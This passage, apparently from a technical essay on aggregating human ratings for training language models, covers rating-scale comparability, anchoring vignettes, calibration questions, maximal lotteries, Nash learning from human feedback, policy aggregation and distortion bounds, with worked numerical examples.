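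Suppose, for example, that everyone gives response X a 3, while half of people give Y a 1 and the other half give it a 4. X has the higher average, by 3 to 2.5. But if each step up the scale is worth twice as much as the one before, so that the scores 1 to 5 stand for utilities of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the order reverses, because X averages 4 and Y averages 4.5. No common relabelling could reverse the order if at least as many people gave X as gave Y a score of 2 or more, 3 or more, and so on up the scale. Here, half of people give Y a 4 or more and nobody gives X that much.

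Bond and Lang treat each answer as covering a range of feelings, which makes it even harder to rank groups securely. Researchers often assume that happiness follows a bell curve and estimate each group's mean and spread from the answers. Suppose one group has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.2. If true happiness is e^u instead of u, people stay in the same order, but a group's average becomes exp(μ + σ²/2), where μ is its original mean and σ its standard deviation. The averages are then 2.01 for the first group and 2.05 for the second, so the second group is now happier on average. Some transformation of the form e^(cu) or −e^(−cu) can reverse any difference in means unless the two standard deviations are exactly equal.

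Bond and Lang examined nine prominent areas of happiness research and found that in all nine, the data failed the conditions for securely ranking groups by happiness. For example, whether men have become happier relative to women depends on whether happiness follows a normal or a log-normal distribution.

Kaiser and Vendrik (2021), in *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research?*, reply that a possible reversal may be far-fetched, because it would require people to use the scale in a strongly non-linear way. In the example with two groups, a rise from 1 to 2 would have to be worth 7.4 times as much as a rise from −1 to 0. They argue from economic and psychological research that people use such scales approximately linearly. They also find that reversals are impossible or implausible for a wide range of demographic variables in German survey data.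 *A Happy Probability* (2024) argues that the useful question is how close a scale's steps are to equal, since small departures may make no practical difference.

This seems right about the size of the steps. A developer who finds that X beats Y on average can work out how uneven the steps would have to be to reverse the result, and ignore the possibility if that much unevenness is absurd. But when the averages are close and people disagree more about one response than the other, slightly uneven steps may be enough to reverse the result.

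Near-linear scale use also doesn't make people's ratings comparable. According to *A Happy Probability*, international happiness rankings assume that 10 out of 10 means the same to a Finn and an American. Both could use even steps while one gave twice as many points as the other for the same increase in happiness. Even given the evidence for linearity, their utilities would then be in the independent affine class, where averages are still meaningless.

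### When scores beat rankings

Wang and Shah prove that keeping only people's rankings discards useful information, even if each person's scores could be any increasing function of the true values. Suppose two items have true values x₁ and x₂, and two reviewers each score one item, assigned at random. Neither reviewer ranks both items, so a method that uses only rankings can do no better than chance at identifying the item with the higher value.

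Picking the item with the higher score isn't reliably better. If one reviewer always scores above the other, the generous reviewer's item always wins, and it is the better item only half the time. Wang and Shah show that every rule without a random element is no better than a coin toss for some pair of reviewers. Their solution is to pick the higher-scoring item with probability

(1 + w(d)) / 2,

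where d is the gap between the scores and w is an increasing function such as d / (1 + d). This finds the better item more than half the time, whatever the two reviewers' scale use.

To see why, suppose item 1 is better. If the first reviewer gets it, its lead in score is D = h₁(x₁) − h₂(x₂). If the second reviewer gets it, the lead is D′ = h₂(x₁) − h₁(x₂). Either lead may be negative, but

D + D′ = [h₁(x₁) − h₁(x₂)] + [h₂(x₁) − h₂(x₂)],

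and both brackets are positive because both functions are increasing. So if the better item trails under one assignment, it leads by more under the other. The rule is more confident about bigger gaps, so it gains more in the second case than it loses in the first.

Suppose the items are worth 3 and 2, one reviewer reports the true value, and the other adds 5. The better item trails by 4 if the accurate reviewer scores it and leads by 6 if the other reviewer does. The rule picks it 10% of the time in the first case and 93% in the second, or 51.4% overall, which is slightly better than a coin toss. In one of Wang and Shah's simulations, the rule made about 9% fewer errors than a coin toss when one reviewer was too generous. When both reported true values, it made about 25% fewer, but picking the higher score would have made none.

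Choosing the better item by average or median score can still be no better than tossing a coin, however many reviewers take part. One reviewer may add so many points to their scores that whichever item they get has the higher average. Wang and Shah instead apply their rule to pairs of reviewers and take a majority vote. They also use the rule to improve rankings, by ordering neighbouring items when the reviewers' own comparisons don't settle which comes first.

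The theorem assumes that an item has the same true value for every reviewer. That assumption may suit papers submitted to a conference, but people can prefer different responses. If Ana and Ben score X and Y by their own preferences, D + D′ becomes Ana's score for X minus her score for Y, plus the same difference for Ben. When both prefer X, the sum is positive and the rule correctly favours X. When they disagree, the rule favours whichever response would have the higher total if both people scored both responses. In the first table, that response is X if Ben's score is 50 + 10u and Y if it is 50 + 20u.

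## Can anchoring vignettes correct for different uses of a rating scale?

An annotator who gives low scores may be strict or dissatisfied, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. To find out, we can have everyone also rate the same few described cases, known as anchoring vignettes. If Ana gives a case a lower score than Ben does, and both understand it the same way, she is applying a stricter standard, and we can interpret her other scores accordingly.

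King, Murray and colleagues (2004) proposed this method in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*. They quote Amartya Sen on why surveys need it. People in Kerala live longer than people anywhere else in India but report the most illness, while people in Bihar, where lives are short and medical care is poor, report some of the least. Taking these answers literally would make Bihar seem healthier than Kerala.

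### One rating and two vignettes

Suppose annotators rate from 1 to 10 how satisfied they are with a chatbot's answer about removing a wine stain. They then use the same scale to rate how satisfied two imaginary people are with the answers they got to the same question. Rosa received an answer that put the right method below a page of warnings, and she took ten minutes to find it. Tom received an answer that gave the method in the first line.

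| | Rosa | Tom | The annotator's own satisfaction | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Ben | 7 | 9 | 8 | 3 |

Ben's 8 is higher than Ana's 6. But Ana says she is more satisfied than Tom, while Ben places himself between Rosa and Tom. The simplest version of the method keeps only this information. A rating falls into category 1 if it is below Rosa's, 2 if it equals hers, 3 if it lies between the two, 4 if it equals Tom's and 5 if it is above his. Ana is in category 5 and Ben in category 3, so the order reverses. (With J vignettes there are 2J + 1 categories.)

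The categories depend only on the order of a person's ratings, so they stay the same whatever increasing function that person uses to turn satisfaction into a score. If we also assume that each person's function is a straight line, we can say more. Let Rosa's satisfaction be 0 and Tom's be 1. If a person's rating is y and their ratings of Rosa and Tom are z₁ and z₂, their own satisfaction is

(y − z₁) / (z₂ − z₁),

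which is 1.5 for Ana and 0.5 for Ben. This looks like rescaling each person's rewards from 0 to 1, but there the end points were each person's own worst and best responses, which may not be equally bad or good. Here the end points are the same two cases for everyone.

### Ties and reversals

Some people give both vignettes the same score or put them in the wrong order. Wand, King and Lau work through every possibility in *anchors*, a guide to their software for the method:

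| Scores for Rosa, Tom and oneself | Possible categories |
|---|---|
| 5, 5, 7 | 5 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 2 to 4 |
| 7, 4, 4 | 1 to 4 |
| 7, 4, 5 | 1 to 5 |

A tie does no harm if the person's own score is above or below both vignettes, but in the last row the answers contain no usable information. A researcher can leave such people out or divide each one equally among the possible categories. King and Wand (2007), in *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses*, instead use a statistical model to estimate the probability of each category from the person's characteristics.

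These choices matter because the problem is common. In a survey on political freedom, 3,500 people rated six vignettes on a five-point scale. Only 773 put them in the order the researchers intended, even allowing for ties, and another 233 gave all six the same score. Wand and colleagues found that different ways of handling the unclear cases led to quite different results.

The intended order was part of the problem. The researchers expected people to rate Kay, who often criticises the government in newspapers, as freer than Michael, who speaks openly but knows that criticism is frowned upon. But 32% rated Michael freer and 24% rated Kay freer. Swapping these two and one other pair in the expected order raised the number of people whose ratings matched it to 1,246.

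### Thresholds that differ between people

King and colleagues also developed a statistical model that tolerates errors in people's ratings. Person i has an actual level μ_i and perceives it with a normally distributed error. The person gives a score of k if the perceived level lies between two thresholds, τ_(k−1) and τ_k. The thresholds depend on characteristics V_i such as country, age and education:

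τ_1 = γ_1 · V_i, and τ_k = τ_(k−1) + exp(γ_k · V_i) for later thresholds.

The exponential is always positive, which keeps the thresholds in order. If people in one country rate themselves higher, they may have higher levels or lower thresholds, and self-ratings alone can't distinguish the two. Vignettes make the distinction possible because each one has the same level for everyone, so any systematic difference in how people score it must come from the thresholds.

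A researcher can ask a subset of people about the vignettes and use the result for everyone with similar characteristics. But the model then gives two people with the same characteristics the same thresholds, even if one of them rates far more severely.

### What has to be true

Both versions require two assumptions. Response consistency means that people use the scale the same way for themselves as for the people in the vignettes. Vignette equivalence means that everyone understands the situation in a vignette the same way, apart from random error.

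Response consistency would fail if annotators judged answers to their own questions more strictly than answers to other people's. Suppose Ben scores his own satisfaction two points lower than he would score the same satisfaction in someone else. By the standard he used for Rosa and Tom, his 8 should be a 10. His corrected satisfaction would then be 1.5 instead of 0.5, the same as Ana's.

Vignette equivalence would fail if annotators filled in the stories with their own tastes. Suppose Ana and Carla use the scale identically and are equally satisfied, so both give their own answer a 6. Both also give Rosa a 3. Ana gives Tom a 5, but Carla loves short answers, assumes that Tom does too, and gives him a 7. The formula puts Ana at 1.5 and Carla at 0.75. The correction treats a difference in taste as a difference in scale use, so their corrected scores differ even though they are equally satisfied.

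For the same reason, a developer can't have everyone rate how much they like a few fixed chatbot responses and use those as anchors. That would assume that everyone likes those responses equally, but developers collect ratings because people disagree about responses. A vignette is safer because people rate Tom's satisfaction rather than their own, but Carla's mistake shows that it isn't completely safe.

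### China and Mexico

King and colleagues first tried the method on a question that asked people how much say they had in getting the government to deal with the issues they cared about. The five answers ran from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". In 2002 they surveyed 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican ones. Mexican voters had recently removed the ruling party in an election widely regarded as free and fair, and nothing similar had happened in China.

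Chinese respondents nevertheless reported having more say. Holding age, sex and education constant, a standard model estimated their say at 0.67 standard deviations of the model's error above that of Mexicans. Everyone also rated how much say five hypothetical people had in getting clean drinking water, which they all lacked. Alison had the most, since her neighbours were about to vote in a candidate who had promised to fix the problem. Moses had the least. He couldn't vote, thought nobody in government cared, and suffered in silence. 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below Moses's. When the thresholds could differ by country, the model's estimate for the Chinese was 0.36 below that for the Mexicans, in the same units.

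The result changed because the estimated thresholds differed between the two countries. The threshold between "no say" and "little say" was 1.06 lower in China than in Mexico. A person whose actual influence is exactly at the Mexican threshold would have a 50% chance of answering "little say" or more in Mexico, but an 86% chance in China.

Nobody had measured political influence independently, so this result is persuasive only because we already believe that Mexicans had more of it. A second study, on eyesight, had a better check, an eye test. People in China and Slovakia said how much difficulty they had recognising someone across a road, and a random half of them took the test. On average, the Slovaks could see at 6 metres what a person with normal vision sees at 8.0 metres. For the Chinese, the equivalent distance was 10.8 metres, which means their eyesight was worse. People's own answers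 showed almost no difference between the countries (0.01), but after the vignette correction they showed clearly worse eyesight in China, by 0.46.

### Tests of the assumptions

*Slipping Anchor?* (Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues, 2011) tested both assumptions. To test vignette equivalence, it checked whether some kinds of people systematically perceive a bigger gap between two vignettes than others do. If they do, the assumption is false. Passing this test doesn't prove the assumption true, because a group that saw every vignette as one point better would also pass. To test response consistency, the paper used objective measures of people's functioning to estimate their response scales without the vignettes. Among older people in England, it rejected both assumptions for ratings of cognition and of physical functioning. A weaker test, which needed fewer assumptions, did not reject response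 consistency for cognition.

Defenders of vignettes reply that the assumptions don't have to hold exactly. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a set of answers to common questions about the method, argues that the correction only has to make the error smaller. If Ben scores himself 3 points too high and the vignettes 2 points too high, correcting his rating cuts the error from 3 points to 1. The two errors should normally be similar because the same person, with the same habits, gives both ratings.

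This is a reasonable defence, but it doesn't guarantee that the correction will reduce error. If Ben scores himself 1 point too high and the vignettes 3 points too high, the correction turns an error of 1 into −2. It helps only if the vignette error has the same sign as the error in the person's own rating and is less than twice as large. The eyesight study is evidence that the correction can help in practice. But satisfaction with a chatbot's answer has no equivalent of an eye chart, so a developer would find it much harder to check whether the correction had helped.

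### Calibration questions

Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid misunderstood stories in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*. They used calibration questions, which have the same true answer for everyone but no physical unit. One asks how dark a grey circle is, from 0 to 100. Ana's answer about a circle can't depend on her sympathy for Rosa or on details she has imagined.

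Their main sample consisted of 3,358 online workers in the United States. Each answered 33 questions about their own well-being and 18 calibration questions. Nine of these were visual, about the darkness of circles, the curviness of lines and the size of regions on a map. The other nine were vignettes, about memory, access to information and crime. Plotting one group's average answers to these questions against another's gave nearly straight lines, so they described each person's scale use with two numbers:

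rating = 60 + α_i + β_i · (w − 60) + error.

Here w is the rating that people would give on average, α_i is higher for generous raters, and β_i is larger for people who spread their ratings out. The constant, estimated from the data, is about 60. The standard deviation of α_i was 7.9 points, and 95% of people had a β_i between 0.4 and 1.6. If the average person rates something 80, someone with α_i = 0 would rate it 68 with a β_i of 0.4 and 92 with a β_i of 1.6.

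Visual questions have a drawback too, since Ana may not use the scale for her life the way she uses it for circles. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that habits common to all the questions account for about three-fifths of the variation in scale use. People's average ratings of the visual items correlated only 0.12 with their average ratings of their own well-being, compared with 0.39 for the vignettes. The vignettes may have captured more of the relevant scale use, or people may have projected their own lives onto them, which would make the vignette correlation misleadingly high.

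Correcting for scale use barely changed estimates of how life satisfaction varies with age, income and other characteristics, but it changed several of the same estimates for anxiety. People's use of the scale differs least near 60 and more towards the ends. In the fitted model, people's ratings of the same thing have a standard deviation of about 8 points when the average rating is 60 and about 15 when it is 20, excluding random error. The largest change was in inequality, where correcting for both scale use and random error reduced the variance of well-being across people by more than half.

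Averages can change as well, because adding up raw ratings weights each person by β_i, much as adding up learned rewards weights each person by 1 / s_i. Suppose half of the annotators have a β_i of 1.5 and prefer response X by 10 points on the common scale, while the other half have a β_i of 0.5 and prefer Y by 20. In raw ratings, the first half put X ahead by 15 points and the second half put Y ahead by 10, so X has the higher average even though Y has the higher average on the common scale.

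The results also show that one person's ratings are hard to correct. With 18 calibration questions, the standard error of a person's β_i averaged 0.27, almost as large as the true spread in β_i between people, which was about 0.3. Since the correction divides by β_i, an estimate near zero can produce absurd results. Benjamin and colleagues therefore correct only population figures such as averages and variances. If the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, reducing it to 0.1 would take about 130 questions.

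A developer also can't solve this problem by predicting scale use from personal characteristics. The characteristics that Benjamin and colleagues measured explained only 7% of the variation in α_i and 14% in β_i. The threshold model described earlier relies on characteristics like these, so it may correct a comparison between countries while missing most of the differences between individuals. *A Hard Test of Individual Heterogeneity in Response Scale Usage*, using evidence from Qatar, similarly criticizes vignette research for concentrating on differences between groups and understating those within culturally cohesive populations.

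These estimates may change, because a revised version of the paper was still to come when The Unjournal's *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025) presented two reviews of it. One reviewer, Caspar Kaiser, called the method a major innovation but wanted more diverse and reliable samples.

### Could this work for AI annotators?

No published study seems to have used anchoring vignettes with people who rate AI responses. The closest work uses anchors with language models that act as judges. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) had such models rate answers to benchmark questions from 1 to 5, including some known to be correct and some known to be wrong. Without the answer key, the models gave the correct answers an average of 3.91 and the wrong ones 2.32. With the key, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60.

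The study used ratings made with the key to set the scale, but the judges rated the other answers without it, which is a problem for response consistency. If we use the linear formula to set wrong answers rated with the key at 0 and correct ones at 1, a typical correct answer rated without the key would score only 0.70, and a typical wrong one 0.22. The judges' uncertainty about which answers are right would then look like a difference in quality.

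*Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (2023) takes a different approach. Human annotators rated language models' answers to questions about documents and explained each rating in writing. GPT-4 then converted the ratings and explanations into scores from 0 to 100 using a fixed set of criteria. The new scores matched experts' reference scores well. This could help when two people write the same criticism but one gives a 2 and the other a 4. However, the method can't measure how much a flaw bothered someone who didn't say so, and it replaces the annotators' different standards with GPT-4's.

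Researchers studying vignettes with AI annotators would first have to choose one thing to measure, such as how much an answer helped the person who asked. The vignettes should then describe concrete requests, answers and outcomes, with levels spread over the range where most real ratings fall. King and colleagues usually used five to seven vignettes but found that two or three well-chosen ones gave much of the benefit. *Anchoring Vignettes* recommends presenting them in random order, after people have rated themselves, so that they don't influence those ratings. *Improving Anchoring Vignettes* argues that this influence can be useful because the vignettes show people what the question means. Researchers could test this for chatbots by randomly varying whether the vignettes come before or after the ratings they are meant to correct.

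Asking annotators directly whether they were more satisfied than Tom would save time, but *Improving Anchoring Vignettes* found that combining the two ratings into a single comparison made people's answers less consistent and less informative.

The study should also include questions with a checkable answer, such as how long a response was on a scale from 0 to 100. Benjamin and colleagues did something similar with people's height and weight, and their correction brought the ratings closer to the physical measurements. Annotators would also need to repeat the exercise, because a correction for generosity could soon be out of date. When people answered again a median of seven weeks later, about half of the variation in α_i and nearly 90% of the variation in β_i persisted.

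### What a perfect correction would compare

If both assumptions hold and there is no random error, everyone's corrected ratings are on one shared scale, and a higher number means more satisfaction whoever gave it. That is enough for maximin, but averaging also requires equal steps in the ratings to represent equal differences in satisfaction, which the calibration data don't establish. Benjamin and colleagues point out that a straight-line relation between two people's ratings doesn't imply a straight-line relation between either person's ratings and what they are rating. For example, Ana and Ben could both be using the same curved scale. In terms of the invariance classes, the correction alone makes ratings level comparable, and full comparability requires an assumption about the size of the steps.

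Even equal corrected ratings don't establish equal welfare. If Ana's and Ben's corrected ratings both match Rosa's, each has judged their own experience to be like the one described for Rosa. Their welfare could still differ, because Ana may have been asking out of curiosity, while Ben had to get the stain out before a job interview. Benjamin and colleagues call their corrected figures "common-scale" well-being and avoid the word "true", because using it would require further philosophical assumptions.

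The correction can also remove something that matters to welfare. People who use a language that chatbots write badly may have low expectations and give 8 to an answer that others would give 4. If they also rate the vignettes generously, the correction lowers their 8, and they gain priority under maximin. That is right if they only use the numbers differently, or if the developer cares about how good the answers are. But low expectations may also make them more pleased with a mediocre answer than others would be. A developer who wants to maximise satisfaction would have to count that pleasure, but can't tell from the vignettes how much of the 8 it accounts for.

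## Can rewards be aggregated without comparing their sizes?

A developer who doesn't trust any common scale for rewards or ratings can use a rule that doesn't require comparing the size of Ana's gain with Ben's. The rules in this section avoid the earlier result that only dictatorships work with independent utilities, because they also use other responses, other policies or a fixed fallback. Each rule still counts something equally for everyone, such as one vote or one share of the possible policies.

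### Maximal lotteries

Majority votes on pairs of responses need no reward scale, but their results can form a cycle. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) repeats a classic example in which a third of people rank three responses in the order X, Y, Z, a third in the order Y, Z, X, and a third in the order Z, X, Y. Two-thirds then prefer X to Y, two-thirds prefer Y to Z, and two-thirds prefer Z to X. No single set of rewards fits these majorities, because X would need a higher reward than Y, Y a higher reward than Z, and Z a higher reward than X.

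A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the responses instead of picking one winner. Let the margin of y over y′ be

M(y, y′) = P(y over y′) − P(y′ over y),

where P is the share of people's choices. A lottery is maximal if its average margin against every other lottery is at least zero, so that no alternative beats it on average. In the circle above, it gives each response a third of the probability. If X instead beats Y with 55% of the choices, Y beats Z with 65% and Z beats X with 75%, the margins are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The maximal lottery then gives X, Y and Z probabilities of 3/9, 5/9 and 1/9. Against X, for instance, Y loses 5/9 × 0.1 and Z gains 1/9 × 0.5, which cancel.

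If one response beats every other in direct comparisons, the maximal lottery always produces it. Unlike the Borda winner, the winner of these comparisons doesn't depend on which alternatives the developer samples most. In the earlier example with two user types, Y narrowly beats both X and Z, so the maximal lottery produces Y however often Z appears. Exact copies of a response don't matter either, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can change the lottery however close they are.

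### Nash learning from human feedback

Nobody can list every possible text and calculate a lottery over the list. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed, applies the same idea to whole policies. The developer uses a model that predicts how often people prefer one response to another, and looks for the policy π that does best against its toughest opponent:

maximise over π: min over π′ of P(π over π′).

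Here P(π over π′) is the chance that people prefer a response from π to one from π′. In practice, the developer trains the policy against opponents based on its own earlier versions, with a penalty that keeps both the policy and its opponents close to the reference policy.

Nash learning counts each judgement as one vote and never compares the sizes of rewards, but noise still affects the outcome. With two responses and no penalty, it always produces the one that wins more comparisons. In the four-annotator example that is B, but the result changes to A, Ana's favourite, if the other three get tired and choose less consistently. As in the pooled model, consistent people have more influence, up to a limit.

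### Counting only the direction of a preference

The developer can remove this effect by counting each person's choices on a pair as one vote for the response they pick more often. B then wins three to one whether or not the others are tired.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, develop this for people whose utilities are weighted sums of known features. Each person reports their weights, which determine how they would decide every question the system will face, and the developer holds a separate vote on each question. Exaggerating doesn't help because only the direction of a preference counts. Lying about the direction doesn't help either, because voting for the worse response can't make the better one more likely. Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider picking one person at random and following that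 person's preferences on every question, which gives people an equal chance of deciding instead of an equal vote.

The drawback is that a weak preference counts as much as a strong one. In the earlier population, 70% of people gain 1 from X and the other 30% lose 5, so X wins by 70 to 30 even though the average utility of Y is 0.8 higher.

The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and co-authors presented in 2024, works with rankings of written statements. Halpern and colleagues list it among the AI mediators that help groups deliberate and reach shared positions. Here too, a participant's ranking doesn't show whether they would find the lower of two statements slightly disappointing or completely unacceptable. When each participant's ranking counts once, both cases have the same weight.

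### Ranking policies by the share they beat

In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) object to adding people's rewards because the result depends on the arbitrary unit used for each person's reward. Instead, they score a policy for each person by the share of all possible policies that the person likes no better than that one.

Suppose there is one prompt with two possible responses, A and B, so a policy is the probability of producing A. If Ana prefers A and Ben prefers B, a policy that produces A 70% of the time scores 70% for Ana and 30% for Ben. Doubling either person's rewards or adding a constant to them doesn't change these scores. With more responses, or with decisions that lead to new situations, each policy is a point in a space with many dimensions, and a share of the policies is a share of that space's volume.

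Several voting rules then carry over to policies. One adds up everyone's shares, as Borda's rule does. Another lets each of n people in turn remove their least-liked policies, roughly 1/n of all policies, and chooses from the rest. A third makes the lowest share as high as possible, and it did best on equality in the paper's tests.

They prove that some policy always scores at least 1/e, or about 37%, for everyone, however many people there are. With a single prompt, the policy in their proof simply produces every response equally often. It ignores what anyone wants, so a developer would look for a policy with a higher minimum. But a much better guarantee isn't always possible. Suppose three people each object to a different one of three responses. Every policy produces somebody's disliked response at least a third of the time. Only 4/9 of policies do this to any given person, so that person's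 share is at most 44%. With more people and more responses of this kind, the limit falls towards 37%. (Alamdari and colleagues illustrate the limit with people who each like a different response, but three such people could all have a share of 5/9.)

Their main test simulated an inspector who can check one of five warehouses at a time. In one version, each of five people cared about a different warehouse, and the researchers multiplied each person's penalties for incidents by a random factor between 0.25 and 5. They rescaled each person's results to a range of 0 to 1, then measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does equally well. The index was 0.44 for the policy with the highest total reward, which almost ignored one person. It was 0.29 for maximin and 0.02 for the policy with the highest minimum share.

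That is a good result if the random factors are meaningless. But if a factor of 5 meant that someone would suffer five times as much from an incident, a utilitarian would want the inspector to favour that person's warehouse. Rescaling the results to a 0-to-1 scale removes that difference before the comparison.

The shares also depend on how the developer lists the options. In the example with A and B, the minimum share is highest when the policy produces each response half the time. If the list also includes a copy of A, three-quarters of the possible policies produce B less than half the time. The policy with the highest minimum share then produces B only 29% of the time, which gives Ana and Ben a share of 50% each.

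For a language model, a full list would contain every possible text, and almost every policy drawn at random would write gibberish. Everyone would prefer any fluent policy to nearly all of these, so the shares would hardly distinguish one fluent policy from another. The developer would have to choose a shorter list, and that choice would affect whose preferences prevail.

The method also needs the relative sizes of each person's own reward gaps. Whether Ana prefers getting B for certain to a 50/50 chance of A or C depends on where B's reward falls between the other two. Learned rewards give these relative sizes only if the noise in her choices is the same for every pair of options.

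### Multiplying gains

Nash's bargaining solution, mentioned earlier, selects the policy with the largest product of people's gains over a disagreement point d, the outcome if they can't agree. Replacing each utility u_i with a_i + b_i u_i, where b_i is positive, changes the product to

Π [(a_i + b_i u_i(π)) − (a_i + b_i u_i(d))]
= (Π b_i) · Π [u_i(π) − u_i(d)].

The shifts cancel, and the product of the b_i is the same for every policy, so the best policy doesn't change. Under this rule, equal proportional changes in gains count equally, so doubling Ana's gain exactly makes up for halving Ben's.

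The reference policy is one candidate for d. In the two-group example, group 1 values A at 2 and B at 0, and group 2 values them at 0 and 1. If the reference policy mixes A and B evenly, maximizing the Nash product leaves it unchanged, as maximin did. If the earlier response C is added, worth 1.5 to group 1 and 0.8 to group 2, the Nash product is highest when the policy always produces C, however consistent either group is. Under maximin, the best mix depended on that consistency. Under both rules, a group keeps any advantage it already has under the reference policy.

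Zhong, Deng and colleagues (2024) study how to train one policy for several parties. In an earlier version of that work, *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*, they subtract each party's lowest reward for the prompt and mention the reference policy as an alternative baseline. If the policy produces A with probability p, the two groups' gains are then 2p and 1 − p, and their product is highest at p = 1/2. For the four annotators, the product is proportional to p(1 − p)³ and is highest at p = 1/4, so each person in effect controls a quarter of the probability, however consistent they are.

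This works only if the policy can mix responses. Zhong and colleagues' algorithm chooses one response per prompt. When only A and B are available, each is the worst response for one of the two groups, so both products are zero and the rule can't choose between them.

A response that nobody wants can also change the result. In the earlier example, Ana values X at 5 and Y at 2, while Ben values them at 0 and 2. If the policy produces X with probability p and Y otherwise, the product is 3p · 2(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2. Adding a response D that Ana values at 2, the same as Y, and Ben values at −2 changes the product to 3p · (4 − 2p), which is highest at p = 1. The policy then always produces X, and Ben loses all his influence, because D is so bad for him that even X counts as a gain over it.

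The 2026 version of the framework drops the minimums and adds the same constant to everyone's rewards, so the product again depends on each person's units.

### How much average utility can be lost?

Methods that ignore the size of people's gains can choose responses with low average utility. Distortion measures how bad this can get. It is the worst-case value, over all populations, of

best achievable average utility / average utility of the chosen policy.

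A distortion of 2 means that the method may deliver only half of the average utility that was available.

Gölz and colleagues calculate it for annotators who follow Bradley–Terry models. Everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the log-odds of a choice equal β times the difference in utility, with the same β for everyone. Nobody's learned rewards can therefore differ by more than β. The results depend on

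K = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is close to β/2 when β is large. With unlimited data and no limit on how far the policy can move from the reference policy, the guarantees are:

| Largest reward difference, β | Choice probability at that difference | Distortion of Nash learning, K | Upper bound for a pooled model, K² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
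| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The pooled model's true distortion may be lower than K², but Gölz and colleagues prove that it is always higher than K and at least about β when β is large.

Nash learning chooses a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons with any other permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility. The Bradley–Terry curve is steepest at an even split, where its slope is 1/4, and flattens as preferences get stronger. A unit of utility for the chosen policy can therefore raise its win rate by at most β/4, while a unit for its rival lowers that rate by at least β/(4K). To win half the time, the chosen policy must have at least 1/K of its rival's average utility.

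If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee less than K when there are many responses. Suppose β = 5, and about 20% of people value one special response at 1 and the others at 0. The remaining 80% value it at 0 and the others at 0.1. People's choices between any two responses then split almost exactly evenly, so the choices can't be used to tell which response is special. Its average utility is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others.

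The gap between the methods widens when the policy has to stay close to the reference policy. Suppose β = 5 again, with these utilities:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.5% of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2.5% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A beats B in 71% of comparisons and has an average utility of 0.195, compared with 0.025 for B. But B wins slightly more often than A against C, 3.1% of the time compared with 3.0%. If C appears 400 times as often as A or B in the training comparisons, the pooled model ranks B above A. This does no harm if the policy can produce C, which has the highest reward. If the reference policy almost never produces C, though, the developer may have to choose between A and B. Using the pooled model then leads to B, which has 87% less average utility than A, while Nash learning leads to A.

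Gölz and colleagues prove that in cases like this the pooled model's distortion can grow exponentially with β. If the developer also chooses which responses to pair, no bound based on β holds. Nash learning's distortion is still at most K. However, the exponential result requires the responses compared in training to be very different from the reference policy's own output. Developers often sample these responses from the model they are training, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the pooled model can be when the compared responses match the reference policy's output.

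### What the benchmark assumes

These bounds are stated in terms of average utility, so they rely on comparing utilities across people, which Nash learning was supposed to avoid. Giving everyone the same β gives them the same noise scale, which puts their utilities in a common unit.

The guarantee can fail if the noise scale differs between people. Suppose half of a population values A at 0.1 and B at 0, with a noise scale of 0.02. The other half values A at 0 and B at 1, with a noise scale of 1. The reward difference is 5 in favor of A for the first half and 1 in favor of B for the second, so A wins 63% of the comparisons and Nash learning chooses it. A's average utility is 0.05 and B's is 0.5, so the distortion is 10. A developer who assumed equal noise would have expected at most 2.53.

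A ratio of averages also needs a meaningful zero, unlike a sum. In the example with the special response, adding 0.5 to all the utilities of the 80% leaves their choices unchanged and keeps everyone between 0 and 1. The averages become 0.60 and 0.48, and the ratio falls from 2.5 to 1.25, while the difference stays at 0.12.

A defender of Nash learning can reply that the assumption appears only in the analysis. The method itself uses win rates, so a developer can run it without believing the assumption. Under the theorem, if people are equally noisy and their utilities lie between 0 and 1, the average utility won't fall below 1/K of the best available.

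This is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't make low distortion a neutral reason to prefer it to a pooled model. A developer who chooses Nash learning for that reason has already accepted a common unit. With enough comparisons from each person, the same developer could fit a separate reward for each person and add them up, which would find the highest average directly. Someone who rejects the common unit needs a different reason, such as that Nash learning without a penalty always picks the response that wins every direct vote, if there is one. That reason depends on the view that each judgement should count as one vote, however much is at stake for the person who makes it.
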